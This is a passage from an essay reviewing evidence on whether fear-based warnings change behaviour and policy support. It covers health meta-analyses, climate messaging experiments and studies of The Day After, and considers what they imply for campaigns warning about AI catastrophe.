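Students who received the plan without a frightening message did not go for the injection. Some fear therefore seems to have been necessary, but beyond that point, providing a map helped more than adding fear. If the same is true of AI, a campaign might gain more letters to Congress by giving people a draft and an address than by making its warning scarier. However, someone who writes to her senator can't tell whether the letter made any difference, whereas a student could protect himself in an afternoon by getting the injection.

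Yarnold (2016), in *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square*, disputes the conclusion that the level of fear didn't affect behaviour. He re-analysed the data with classification trees, which repeatedly split people into groups that behaved differently, and concluded that fear and a specific plan strengthened each other's effects. This would fit the EPPM better than the original interpretation. But fewer than a dozen students got the injection, so any analysis of who went depends on very few people.

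### Four meta-analyses

Small experiments can come out either way by chance. A meta-analysis reduces the effect of chance by averaging effect sizes across many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Witte and Allen (2000) covered experiments that varied how frightening a message was. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and recorded what people did afterwards. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, included any experiment that compared a fear appeal with a weaker one or with none, and counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, made the same comparison but left out attitudes and required enough detail about each message to classify what it told people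 about the remedy.

| Meta-analysis | Size | Average effect of a strong warning (d) | Strong warning with low or no efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | About 100 studies | 0.2 to 0.3 | Most defensive reactions |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | 0.31, when efficacy was high | No significant effect on behaviour |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.21 when the message said nothing about efficacy |
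| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.18 when the message did not say whether the remedy works |

An effect of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of the people who saw the stronger warning scored above the average of those who didn't. This is a modest gain, but people who run campaigns that reach millions often accept a smaller one.

Witte and Allen found the most behaviour change when a strong warning came with a strong case for the remedy, and the most defensive reactions when it came with a weak one. People can react defensively and still change their behaviour, so the second finding doesn't show that such warnings did harm. Bigsby and Albarracín also criticise Witte and Allen's final analysis for counting a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of efficacy information, which hides any difference between the two, and for using an ordinary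 statistical test instead of the version designed for meta-analysis.

The meta-analyses found that, across groups of people, persuasion rises with fear in a roughly straight line. This doesn't support Janis's upside-down U, in which persuasion falls once people become too frightened. But Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer experiments, such as one by Meczkowski, Dillard and Shen (2016), that track each person's fear over time and find a curve. Janis may therefore have been right about individuals, even though groups that receive a scarier message are on average more persuaded.

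### Why six studies and 248 samples disagree

In a typical fear-appeal experiment, such as the dental lectures, everyone receives the same recommendation and only the threat varies. If the recommendation is good, the experiment shows whether fear helps people who have a good remedy, but not what fear does to people who have none. More experiments like this would only make the first estimate more precise. Peters and colleagues therefore insisted on experiments with all four combinations of high and low threat and high and low efficacy. They also insisted on measuring behaviour because, as the tetanus study showed, a warning can improve people's intentions without changing what they do.

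Suppose that the group with high threat and high efficacy did best. Peters and colleagues found that lowering the threat cost about 0.31 of a standard deviation, and that lowering efficacy instead cost 0.71. So people who received a strong warning with a weak remedy did about 0.40 worse than people who received a weak warning with a strong remedy. To find out whether the strong warning did harm, they have to be compared with people who received neither:

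effect of threat at low efficacy ≈ effect of efficacy at low threat − 0.40

Peters and colleagues found no significant effect of efficacy when the threat was low. If the true effect was zero, a strong warning with a weak remedy lowered the recommended behaviour by about 0.40. If it was 0.3 but six studies were too few to detect it, the reduction was 0.10. These estimates are rough because averages from a meta-analysis don't add up exactly. Peters and colleagues also found no significant effect of threat in either direction when efficacy was low, so their results are compatible with harm but don't establish it.

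Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data and tested many conditions in which theorists had expected fear appeals to fail. They found few in which the appeals didn't work and none in which they backfired. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, about twice that of messages without one, but both effects were positive. However, messages with and without an efficacy statement often came from different experiments with different topics and audiences, a problem Peters and colleagues tried to avoid. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap or hide a worse result.

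A warning can also work on average even if some people react badly to it. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of ways to build support for childhood vaccination, warns that defensive reactions may be most common among the people at greatest risk. A smoking warning could then appear effective on average because it persuaded occasional smokers, even if heavy smokers ignored it.

Individual studies have also found unwelcome effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased people's belief in the false link between vaccines and autism. Lack of a remedy can't easily explain this boomerang effect on belief, since the parents could have had their children vaccinated. The pictures may have made them think of other dangers to children.

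*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments on road safety warnings, with 3,044 participants. Films and pictures of crashes greatly increased fear (a correlation of 0.64) but hardly affected driving (0.03, which could easily be chance). Most of the experiments asked people how they intended to drive, and a few measured their speed in a simulator or a video test. Any driver can slow down, though young men who take pride in driving fast may not want to, and Carey and colleagues mention evidence that reminders of death make some of them drive more dangerously.

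### The exchange of 2018

In a 2018 article, Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and three colleagues called the belief in fear appeals false. They argued that health campaigns rely on fear because it seems obvious that frightened people will change, but that the evidence supports using fear only in rare cases. They thought campaigners should worry about people with low efficacy, who are common among those that campaigns most want to reach. Someone who has tried to quit smoking five times already knows that it kills, and may need help quitting more than another graphic warning.

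Noel Brewer, Marissa Hall and Seth Noar defended pictorial warnings on cigarette packets in a published comment on the article. Brewer and colleagues had earlier run a four-week trial in which about 2,100 American smokers carried their cigarettes in packets with either pictorial warnings or the existing text warnings. Forty per cent of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of those with text. This is good evidence that frightening pictures can prompt attempts to quit outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about warnings that offer no remedy, because smokers already know that the remedy is to stop.

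Benjamin White and Dolores Albarracín also replied, defending the experimental evidence that fear appeals change behaviour. The dispute was partly between the teams behind the meta-analyses, since Kok and Peters had written the one with six studies and Albarracín had co-written Tannenbaum's. Both sides agree that a warning works best with a credible remedy, but they disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how confident the audience is. Kok and colleagues think it safer to assume little confidence, while their opponents rely on the average effect, which is positive.

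*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, found 54 articles on fear appeals, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. The appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, an experiment by Sato and Takasaki that used flipcharts about tetanus, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. More experiments that measure only attitudes and intentions won't settle whether fear appeals change behaviour.

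### Less good or harm

Bigsby and Albarracín come closest to a direct answer because they separated fear appeals that said the remedy works, those that didn't mention whether it works, and those that cast doubt on it. Appeals that said the remedy works had an effect of 0.35. Those that didn't mention whether it works had an effect of 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data) from 0.08 to 0.27. On average, these warnings were about half as effective but still helped, since the whole interval is above zero.

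Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive effect of 0.23 in 17 comparisons. Eight comparisons, with 543 people in all, tested messages suggesting both that the remedy was ineffective and that people would struggle to carry it out. Under the EPPM, such messages should send people into fear control, but they had a positive effect of 0.17. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may have written their frightening messages more persuasively than the comparison messages, which could explain the effect. They also think there are too few studies of discouraging messages to draw conclusions.

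Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). This is surprising, because self-efficacy is essential in both the EPPM and Rogers's later theory. But only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy information separately from information about the remedy, and telling people that they can do something may not make them believe it. A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues examined attempts to raise people's sense of risk that also changed their beliefs about efficacy. The effect was 0.98 for attempts that raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy, and 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy, though each figure came from fewer than ten comparisons.

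A smaller analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín gives more reason to worry about harm. Across the 15 manuscripts that varied the remedy information within frightening messages, better information improved intentions and behaviour by 0.79. If a warning with a good remedy beats the control group by only 0.35, and removing the good information lowers the outcome by 0.79, the same warning without it would end up 0.44 below the control group. This subtraction combines results from different sets of studies. In some of them, the weaker message also told people that the remedy didn't work or was hard to carry out, which is worse than not mentioning the remedy. Still, the result resembles the one from Peters and colleagues, and both come from experiments designed to isolate the effect of efficacy.

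A health warning that doesn't explain why its remedy would work is probably less helpful than one that does, but not harmful. Averages across many trials support this, and the few stricter experiments don't show harm, though they don't rule it out. The evidence for harm is strongest when a message tells people that nothing will help, so an AI warning that dismisses every proposed treaty as unworkable would be more likely to backfire than one that doesn't mention treaties.

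Even so, the effect of 0.18 for health messages that say nothing about efficacy is probably too optimistic a guide to AI warnings that offer no remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín put a message in this category if it failed to link the recommended behaviour to a good outcome, so it could still recommend something. Readers of the health messages also had other sources of confidence. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows people who have quit, while a reader of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement may never have heard of any policy that could prevent extinction.

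### From health behaviour to public policy

Almost all of these trials measured whether people would protect themselves, not whether they would support a policy. A smoker who is frightened into quitting may oppose a higher tobacco tax, and another who has no intention of quitting may want the government to stop his children from starting. Health trials therefore can't show whether fear makes people approve of a law, let alone rank the subject above rent or hospital staffing.

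Demirtaş-Madran cites research from the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who feared the virus more viewed proposed public restrictions more favourably. But researchers can't assign people to fear a virus as they can assign them to read a leaflet, and anxious people may favour restrictions for other reasons. The pandemic also differs from superintelligence in that people could see the virus killing others when they answered, and many countries already had the restrictions in force.

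Trials also tend to remove the easiest way to avoid a warning, which is not to look at it. Students in a lecture hall can't skip the slides, and people in an experiment generally read what the researcher gives them, but someone who comes across an AI documentary on a streaming service can watch something else. A trial could find that a film persuades everyone who watches it and still overstate the film's effect on the public, if the people it would frighten most choose not to watch.

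The effect of a warning also depends heavily on its topic. About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Warnings about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, and those about vaccines, other diseases and weight 0.52. Dental warnings had an effect of only 0.10, which suggests that Janis and Feshbach chose a subject on which warnings have little effect. Warnings about the environment and society, the category closest to AI policy, had the smallest effect, 0.06 across 11 comparisons with 2,228 people.

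## What experiments with climate warnings found

The weak effect of environmental warnings matters because climate change is the well-studied danger that most resembles an AI catastrophe. In both cases, the possible harm is enormous, many people think of it as remote, and no one can carry out the main remedies alone. For climate change, those remedies are public policies such as carbon taxes and international agreements.

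Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, note that American liberals worry about climate change more than conservatives do, and that people with strong political commitments tend to avoid or argue against information that contradicts their views. A conservative may therefore reject a climate warning for political reasons, without feeling afraid. Warnings about AI have had less time to become associated with a political party.

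People have also heard about climate change for decades, from the news and from films such as *The Day After Tomorrow* and *An Inconvenient Truth*, but this has not always made them more worried. The share of Americans who told Gallup that claims about global warming were exaggerated rose from 31 per cent in 1997 to 48 per cent in 2010, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*. Another warning may have little effect on someone who has already heard hundreds, so climate experiments could understate the effect of a first warning about AI. But people who have heard about climate change for years also know of remedies, such as solar panels, while people reading a warning about AI may not know of any.

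### Frightening pictures and apocalyptic articles

O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, ran two studies of how people respond to pictures and other symbols of climate change. Frightening images drew attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to leave people feeling unable to act. Unthreatening images connected with everyday life engaged people more. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that fear is generally a poor way to motivate "genuine personal engagement".

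These images raised perceived threat and lowered self-efficacy, a combination that should lead to fear control according to the EPPM. But someone who feels powerless when she looks at a melting ice sheet may still want her government to tax carbon. The studies are better evidence of how such images make people feel than of whether they reduce support for a policy.

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer offered a different reason why frightening messages might fail. They argued that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. If climate change will kill children who did nothing to cause it, the world is not just. Someone who strongly believes in a just world may find it easier to doubt climate change than to give up that belief.

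In the first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. They then read a news article that began with scientific facts and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who read about solutions became less sceptical. Those who read about an apocalypse became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, Willer, one of the researchers, advised using less apocalyptic language and presenting solutions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, because the articles' endings differed in both.

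Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, which involved 45 people in 15 American cities. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled ones with the opposite message. Everyone then watched a frightening video about global warming. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Because everyone saw the same video, the experiment tests the explanation based on just-world belief, but not whether a frightening video does worse than a milder one or none. With fewer than 25 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced the difference.

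### Threats and remedies in the news

Many Americans learned about climate change from television news, which often reported the threat separately from what could be done about it. Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman analysed 440 transcripts about climate change from ABC, CBS and NBC from the six years up to 2011. According to the University of Michigan's *Network news climate change stories rarely report both impact, action*, 60 per cent of the broadcasts mentioned the effects of climate change and 59 per cent mentioned something people or governments could do about it, but only about 23 per cent mentioned both.

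If the two subjects had appeared independently, about 35 per cent of the broadcasts would have contained both (0.60 × 0.59). Broadcasters combined them less often than that. Of the broadcasts that mentioned effects, roughly six in ten offered viewers no response.

When the networks did mention a response, they usually presented it as a fight between politicians and interest groups, and said less about whether it would reduce emissions. Hart thought this would make viewers doubt that the government would ever act. *Polarizing news?*, an analysis of four leading American newspapers from 2006 to 2011, found that *The Wall Street Journal* was the least likely to discuss the threat of climate change and the most likely to suggest that efforts to address it would fail.

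A later experiment, Hart and Feldman's *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (2016), supports Hart's concern. It varied what news stories implied about people's political influence. A story that made political action seem manageable increased readers' confidence that they could take part. A single story suggesting that officials would not listen lowered readers' belief that officials respond to the public. News about AI laws that focuses on lobbying and deadlock might also lower that belief, even though it names a remedy.

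### Why adding a remedy did not add activism

Feldman and Hart's earlier experiment tested whether a warning with a remedy leads to more political action than a warning without one. In June 2014 they randomly assigned 425 American adults to read one of four news articles. The control article described only the expected damage from climate change. The other three described the same damage and a government proposal to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30 per cent, and each added a different reason for confidence:

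- It was easy for ordinary people to comment on the proposal (internal efficacy, a political form of self-efficacy).
- The government would take their comments into account (external efficacy).
- The proposal would work, and might lead China and India to set stricter limits of their own (response efficacy).

All three reasons increased hope. On a scale from 1 to 7, hope averaged 3.23 among people who read only about the damage and 4.24 among those who read that the plan would work, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But none of the articles made people significantly more inclined to contact officials, sign petitions, join protests or give money. They also had no significant effect on whether people wanted to comment on the proposal. Across the whole sample, 21 per cent said they would like to.

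A likely reason is that fear also motivated people to act. People who felt one point more hope were 0.32 points more inclined to take political action, and those who felt one point more fear were 0.20 points more inclined, although Feldman and Hart had expected fear to reduce activism. Among political moderates, reading that the plan would work increased activism by an estimated 0.29 points through greater hope but reduced it by 0.22 points through lower fear, nearly canceling the gain.

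Conservatives responded only to the claim that the plan would work, which made them more hopeful and may also have made them more afraid. When the article contained no remedy, they were less afraid than other readers. Hearing of a workable plan may have made the danger seem more real to them, or some may have feared the regulation itself.

These estimates depend on an untested assumption. Feldman and Hart assigned people to articles but not to emotions, so people already inclined towards activism may have felt every emotion more strongly. The control article was also a third as long as the others. And because everyone read about the damage, the experiment can't show whether a warning without a remedy is worse than no warning. It does show that adding a remedy can make people more hopeful without making them more willing to act.

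### Hope about progress

Messages that increase hope can also make a danger seem smaller. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) used the news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. They gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to reduce climate change. It also did not increase their sense that they could make a difference, and such an increase was the main reason to expect the message to work.

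An earlier survey of 574 people by Hornsey and Fielding had similar results. Negative emotions were strongly associated with motivation to reduce climate change and with feelings of efficacy, while hope was much more weakly associated with both. If distress usually led to helplessness, the most distressed people should have felt least able to act.

But the optimistic message told people that the problem was already getting better, while Feldman and Hart's articles told them that it could get better if the government adopted a plan. People can relax after hearing the first message, but the second still gives them something to support. The corresponding messages about AI would be that companies have made their systems much safer, and that a treaty could make them safe. If experiments call both of these "hopeful", they could reach opposite conclusions about how hope affects public support.

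Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that similarly separated constructive hope ("humanity will rise to the occasion") from false hope, such as the belief that nature will solve the problem. It also separated constructive doubt, such as doubt that most people will take individual action, from fatalistic doubt that humans can affect the climate at all. People with more constructive hope or constructive doubt were more supportive of climate policies and more willing to take political action, while people with more false hope or fatalistic doubt were less so. Someone can therefore have little faith in other people and still want a law, perhaps because a law doesn't rely on everyone volunteering. Because this was a survey, political engagement may have shaped people's hopes and doubts rather than the reverse.

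### One warning and four outcomes

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a frightening illustrated text about the consequences of climate change. It told readers that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

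Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for nine policies, and whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for certain numbers among the 60 on each page. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

| Outcome | Measure | Effect of the frightening text |
|---|---|---|
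| Belief in climate change | Four statements, rated from 0 to 100 | No reduction on average |
| Policy support | Nine policies, rated from 0 to 100 | No reduction on average, but lower support among people with low or moderate belief |
| Sharing | Willingness to share a post | 12.1 per cent more sharing, the largest increase of the 11 |
| Effortful action | Pages completed, from 0 to 8 | Fewer trees |

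Of the 11 methods tested, the frightening text increased sharing the most but reduced tree planting. Neither result is much help in predicting support for a carbon tax. The best method for increasing policy support was to have people write a letter for a child to read in the future, which raised support by only 2.6 points out of 100.

The frightening text probably reduced tree planting partly because participants ran short of time, so the result is weaker evidence that fear leads to inaction than it first appears. Helplessness may explain some of the rest of the reduction. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have felt that planting a tree was futile against such a large problem. But the letter and an appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, although neither was a message of doom. All the methods that reduced tree planting were among the most time-consuming, and participants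 who had expected a 15-minute survey may have run out of patience before the last task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other methods increased tree planting, but the frightening text did not.

*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, a preprint, looks more closely at the 5,167 people who read the frightening text. Their self-reported fear, anger, anxiety, depression and guilt all increased after they read it, and people with more of these emotions did better on all four outcomes, including the effortful task. Indifference predicted poor outcomes more strongly than helplessness did.

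This is consistent with the finding that the text reduced tree planting. Suppose that readers who are very upset plant six trees each and readers who feel little plant four, but that they would have planted seven and five without the text. The text then reduced planting in both groups, even though the upset readers planted more. People who already care about the climate probably both get more upset and plant more, so only a comparison with the control group can show the text's effect.

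The same caution applies to inferring an effect on one of the four outcomes from an effect on another. The letter increased support for climate policy but reduced tree planting, even though people who supported more climate policy also planted more trees in every group in the trial.

The effect on policy support among doubters may matter most for AI. People whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65 on the 100-point scale supported climate policies less after reading the frightening text. The boundary is rough because the researchers had to estimate these initial beliefs statistically. Doubters also became more willing to share the post, so a campaign that judged its success by shares could be losing support among the people it most needed to persuade.

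The EPPM predicts that doubters will ignore the message, so it doesn't explain well why they would turn against the remedy. A better explanation seems to be that they were irritated by a message they considered exaggerated, or politically hostile to the people who usually send such messages. Doubters were a minority in this trial, where belief in climate change averaged 85.7 out of 100. They may be a larger share of the audience for warnings about human extinction from AI, which many people consider unlikely. If they react the same way, average support for policy could fall.

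None of the 11 methods in the trial reduced average belief in climate change. This is also evidence against a broad reading of Feinberg and Willer's result, in which apocalyptic messages generally make people doubt the danger. Vlasceanu and colleagues didn't measure belief in a just world, so the trial was not a replication, and a smaller group of people might still react as Feinberg and Willer described.

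### Experiments since the 63-country trial

*Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025) describes an active debate among researchers about how much fear to use. Some think warnings alone leave people hopeless, while others think people become complacent without warnings.

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to encourage people to share information without making them less willing to act. They randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or messages, or to a control group. In four of the exercises, people imagined and wrote about either a bad future that could follow from ignoring climate change or a good one that could follow from acting on it, with themselves or a fictional character at the centre. The good and bad versions involve the same kind of task, so comparing them tests fear against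 hope more fairly than comparing a long frightening text with a short passage from a novel.

Sinclair and colleagues report that some of their methods increased both sharing and climate action without backfiring, which suggests that the conflict between outcomes in the 63-country trial is avoidable. But they measured action mainly by asking people what they intended to do, such as eat vegan meals, volunteer or donate. Such questions would probably have missed the harm in the earlier trial, which appeared when people had to do something tedious. Support for climate policy was also not among their main outcomes, so the experiment is better evidence of how to get people to change their habits than of how to win their approval for a law.

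## What films about nuclear war and climate disaster did to opinion

The climate experiments mostly tested short texts and images that people had little reason to seek out. Some campaigners expect much more from a feature film, which millions of people might choose to watch and then discuss. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that a film that ends with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people) destroying humanity may be the only way to change public opinion. According to the post, technical essays will never persuade most people, but fear for their own and their grandchildren's lives might.

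The post relies on precedents including *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war; *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a thriller about sudden climate change; and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary about global warming. Researchers surveyed audiences of all three films when they came out, and the results are less encouraging than the post suggests.

### A nuclear war without a remedy

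ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched, more than half of all American adults, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Weeks of controversy before the broadcast had made the audience tens of millions larger than expected.

*The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and some airmen in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. Most of the main characters are dead or dying by the end. Officials in President Reagan's administration had been telling the public that people could survive a nuclear war, and one had claimed that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. The film was an effective answer to such claims, but it contained almost nothing about prevention. None of the characters expresses a political opinion. Supporters of the government's policy considered a reference to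 the American missiles due to go to West Germany inflammatory, and the film-makers cut it.

David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people feeling hopeless because it didn't address how to prevent a nuclear war. Critics of AI catastrophe narratives make the same complaint today. Gergen had a political reason to complain, since the administration's plan for preventing war was deterrence, or keeping enough nuclear weapons that no enemy would dare to attack.

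Viewers could easily find a remedy outside the film. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties with discussion guides. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an allied group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. ABC refused to carry an advertisement for an antinuclear telephone line during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. But immediately after the film it interviewed the Secretary of State, George Shultz, who presented the horrors on screen as a reason for existing US policy. Many viewers therefore heard two contradictory remedies, so the broadcast was not a clean test of a warning without a remedy.

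### Worry, helplessness, policy and activism

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film. The clearest change was that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war, although this faded after several weeks. Fiske calls this salience, but it is a weaker result than a rise in the share of people naming nuclear war as the country's most important problem.

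The film also made people more worried, though not every study found this. In a 1985 article on the film's political impact, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found the increase mainly among less-educated viewers. People also became more pessimistic about the aftermath of a war, including their chances of survival and the supply of food and medical care. The emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks.

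Researchers disagree about whether *The Day After* made people feel helpless. Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on political efficacy, the belief that one can influence what the government does. But Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war in the second survey. Respondents also reported more passive emotions and less desire to survive a nuclear war, but they had become more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

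These results fit poorly with the EPPM, which predicts that people will turn to fear control and lose interest in activism when perceived threat rises and efficacy falls. The model could still hold if efficacy fell only slightly and stayed high enough for danger control. People who feel helpless may also still like to tell an interviewer that they intend to do something.

The film did not change what people wanted the government to do. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports, based on surveys taken from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found an effect on nuclear policy preferences. One reason may be that about 77 per cent of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze by both sides, which left little room for an increase. But this doesn't explain why opinions about defence spending, a much more divisive subject, didn't change either.

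Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They also found no shift in views of nuclear war or defence. Although the film's director described it as an attempt to call President Reagan a liar, it seems to have made Reagan slightly more popular, which the researchers attributed to people rallying round the flag.

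Few people took political action. Some rang an antinuclear telephone line or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, but Fiske notes that they mainly wanted information. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count the calls they received, but Fiske found no flood of calls or letters there. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, one of the towns destroyed in the film. Because campaigners had planned such events in advance, the events show how an organised movement can use a film rather than how frightened viewers act by themselves.

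Fiske's comparison of antinuclear activists with everyone else suggests why so few people became activists. Activists held only slightly stronger opinions than the average citizen. The main differences were that they thought about nuclear war much more often, had concrete images of it, and believed citizens could help prevent it. A frightening film can give viewers those images and make them think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks, but *The Day After* gave them no reason to believe their efforts would matter. This evidence is only correlational, and joining a movement may itself make people feel more effective.

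### One film, two conclusions

Viewers often took the film as support for the remedy they already favoured. A television news programme followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought the film would shake people out of complacency and get them to speak up. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The families agreed about the film's message, but neither changed its mind.

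Fiske would expect this, since psychologists have found that thinking about a subject tends to make people's existing opinions more extreme. If the film pushed supporters of a freeze and supporters of deterrence further apart, the average could stay the same while individual opinions changed. But most of the published studies tested for a shift in the average, and two families chosen by a television programme can't show how common such polarisation was.

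An AI catastrophe film that presents no solution could divide its audience in a similar way. One viewer might conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, and another that the United States must build it before China does. The second viewer would be more frightened of AI than before and less willing to support a pause.

### Who watched, and what else they heard

Researchers could not randomly assign Americans to watch *The Day After* at home, so they mostly compared people before and after the broadcast, or viewers with non-viewers. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* describes one such study, which found that watching the film had no effect, but that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards would have found that viewers felt more politically capable, and might have attributed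 this to the film. Similarly, people who were already worried about nuclear war may have been more likely to watch.

The audience had also heard for weeks that the film would upset them. Psychiatrists advised against watching it alone, and some education specialists wanted to keep younger children away. Fiske cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues suggesting that such expectations probably made the film more upsetting. (Hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet.)

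Publicity also affected people who didn't watch. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes across their whole sample, which makes it hard to say how much the film itself did. Subtracting the change among non-viewers from the change among viewers gives the effect of watching, but leaves out the effect of the publicity the film generated. This difference is the better measure of how watching a frightening film affects people. A campaigner deciding whether to pay for a film would care more about the combined effect, if she could be sure of attracting as much publicity.

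Opinion was also changing for other reasons. In a master's thesis on nuclear fear in the 1980s, Powell points out that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared. Two months before the broadcast, the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, which hardened many Americans' views of the Soviet Union. A survey that compares opinions several weeks apart can easily pick up these changes.

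These problems make the findings on worry and helplessness uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the finding on policy. Self-selection and publicity would usually make a film look more persuasive than it was, yet researchers using different questions, samples and dates still found no change in policy views. Most of them stopped looking within weeks or months, however, and a film could in principle have influenced how a teenager voted years later. Six months after the broadcast, one high-school student told reporters that the film would probably affect his first vote, while another said his friends had thought it a flop.

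### The president as a viewer

A film could change policy without changing public opinion if it persuaded a leader. Craig (2023) claims that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of *The Day After*, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The LessWrong post repeats a version of this story.

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and mentioned the plan to have Shultz "take it over" in the interview after the broadcast.

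The second entry also has evidence of other influences. Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. That day the Defense Secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". Earlier that month the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of a real attack.

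In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, which fits Craig's timing, but the briefing and the fear of accidental war could explain the speech equally well. Overpeck finds no immediate effect of the film on foreign policy. Reagan continued to insist on the missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the two countries resumed arms talks. In his memoirs, Reagan wrote that he had ordered faster research into missile defence after realising that some military officers on both sides thought a nuclear war could be won. The record shows that the film distressed him and perhaps that it contributed to a change with several causes, but not that it turned him towards arms control.

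Much like the Levys, he first took a vivid warning as support for the remedy he already favoured. Campaigners who hope to frighten a president about AI would face the same risk. A leader who came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone might propose a treaty, or might fund a national project to build it first under government control.

### Climate films

*The Day After Tomorrow* shows global warming shutting down an ocean current and plunging the northern hemisphere into an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults shortly before the film opened in 2004 and again a few weeks later. People who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, considered it a higher priority for government, and were more willing to act on it. These differences remained after he controlled for age, education, politics and similar characteristics.

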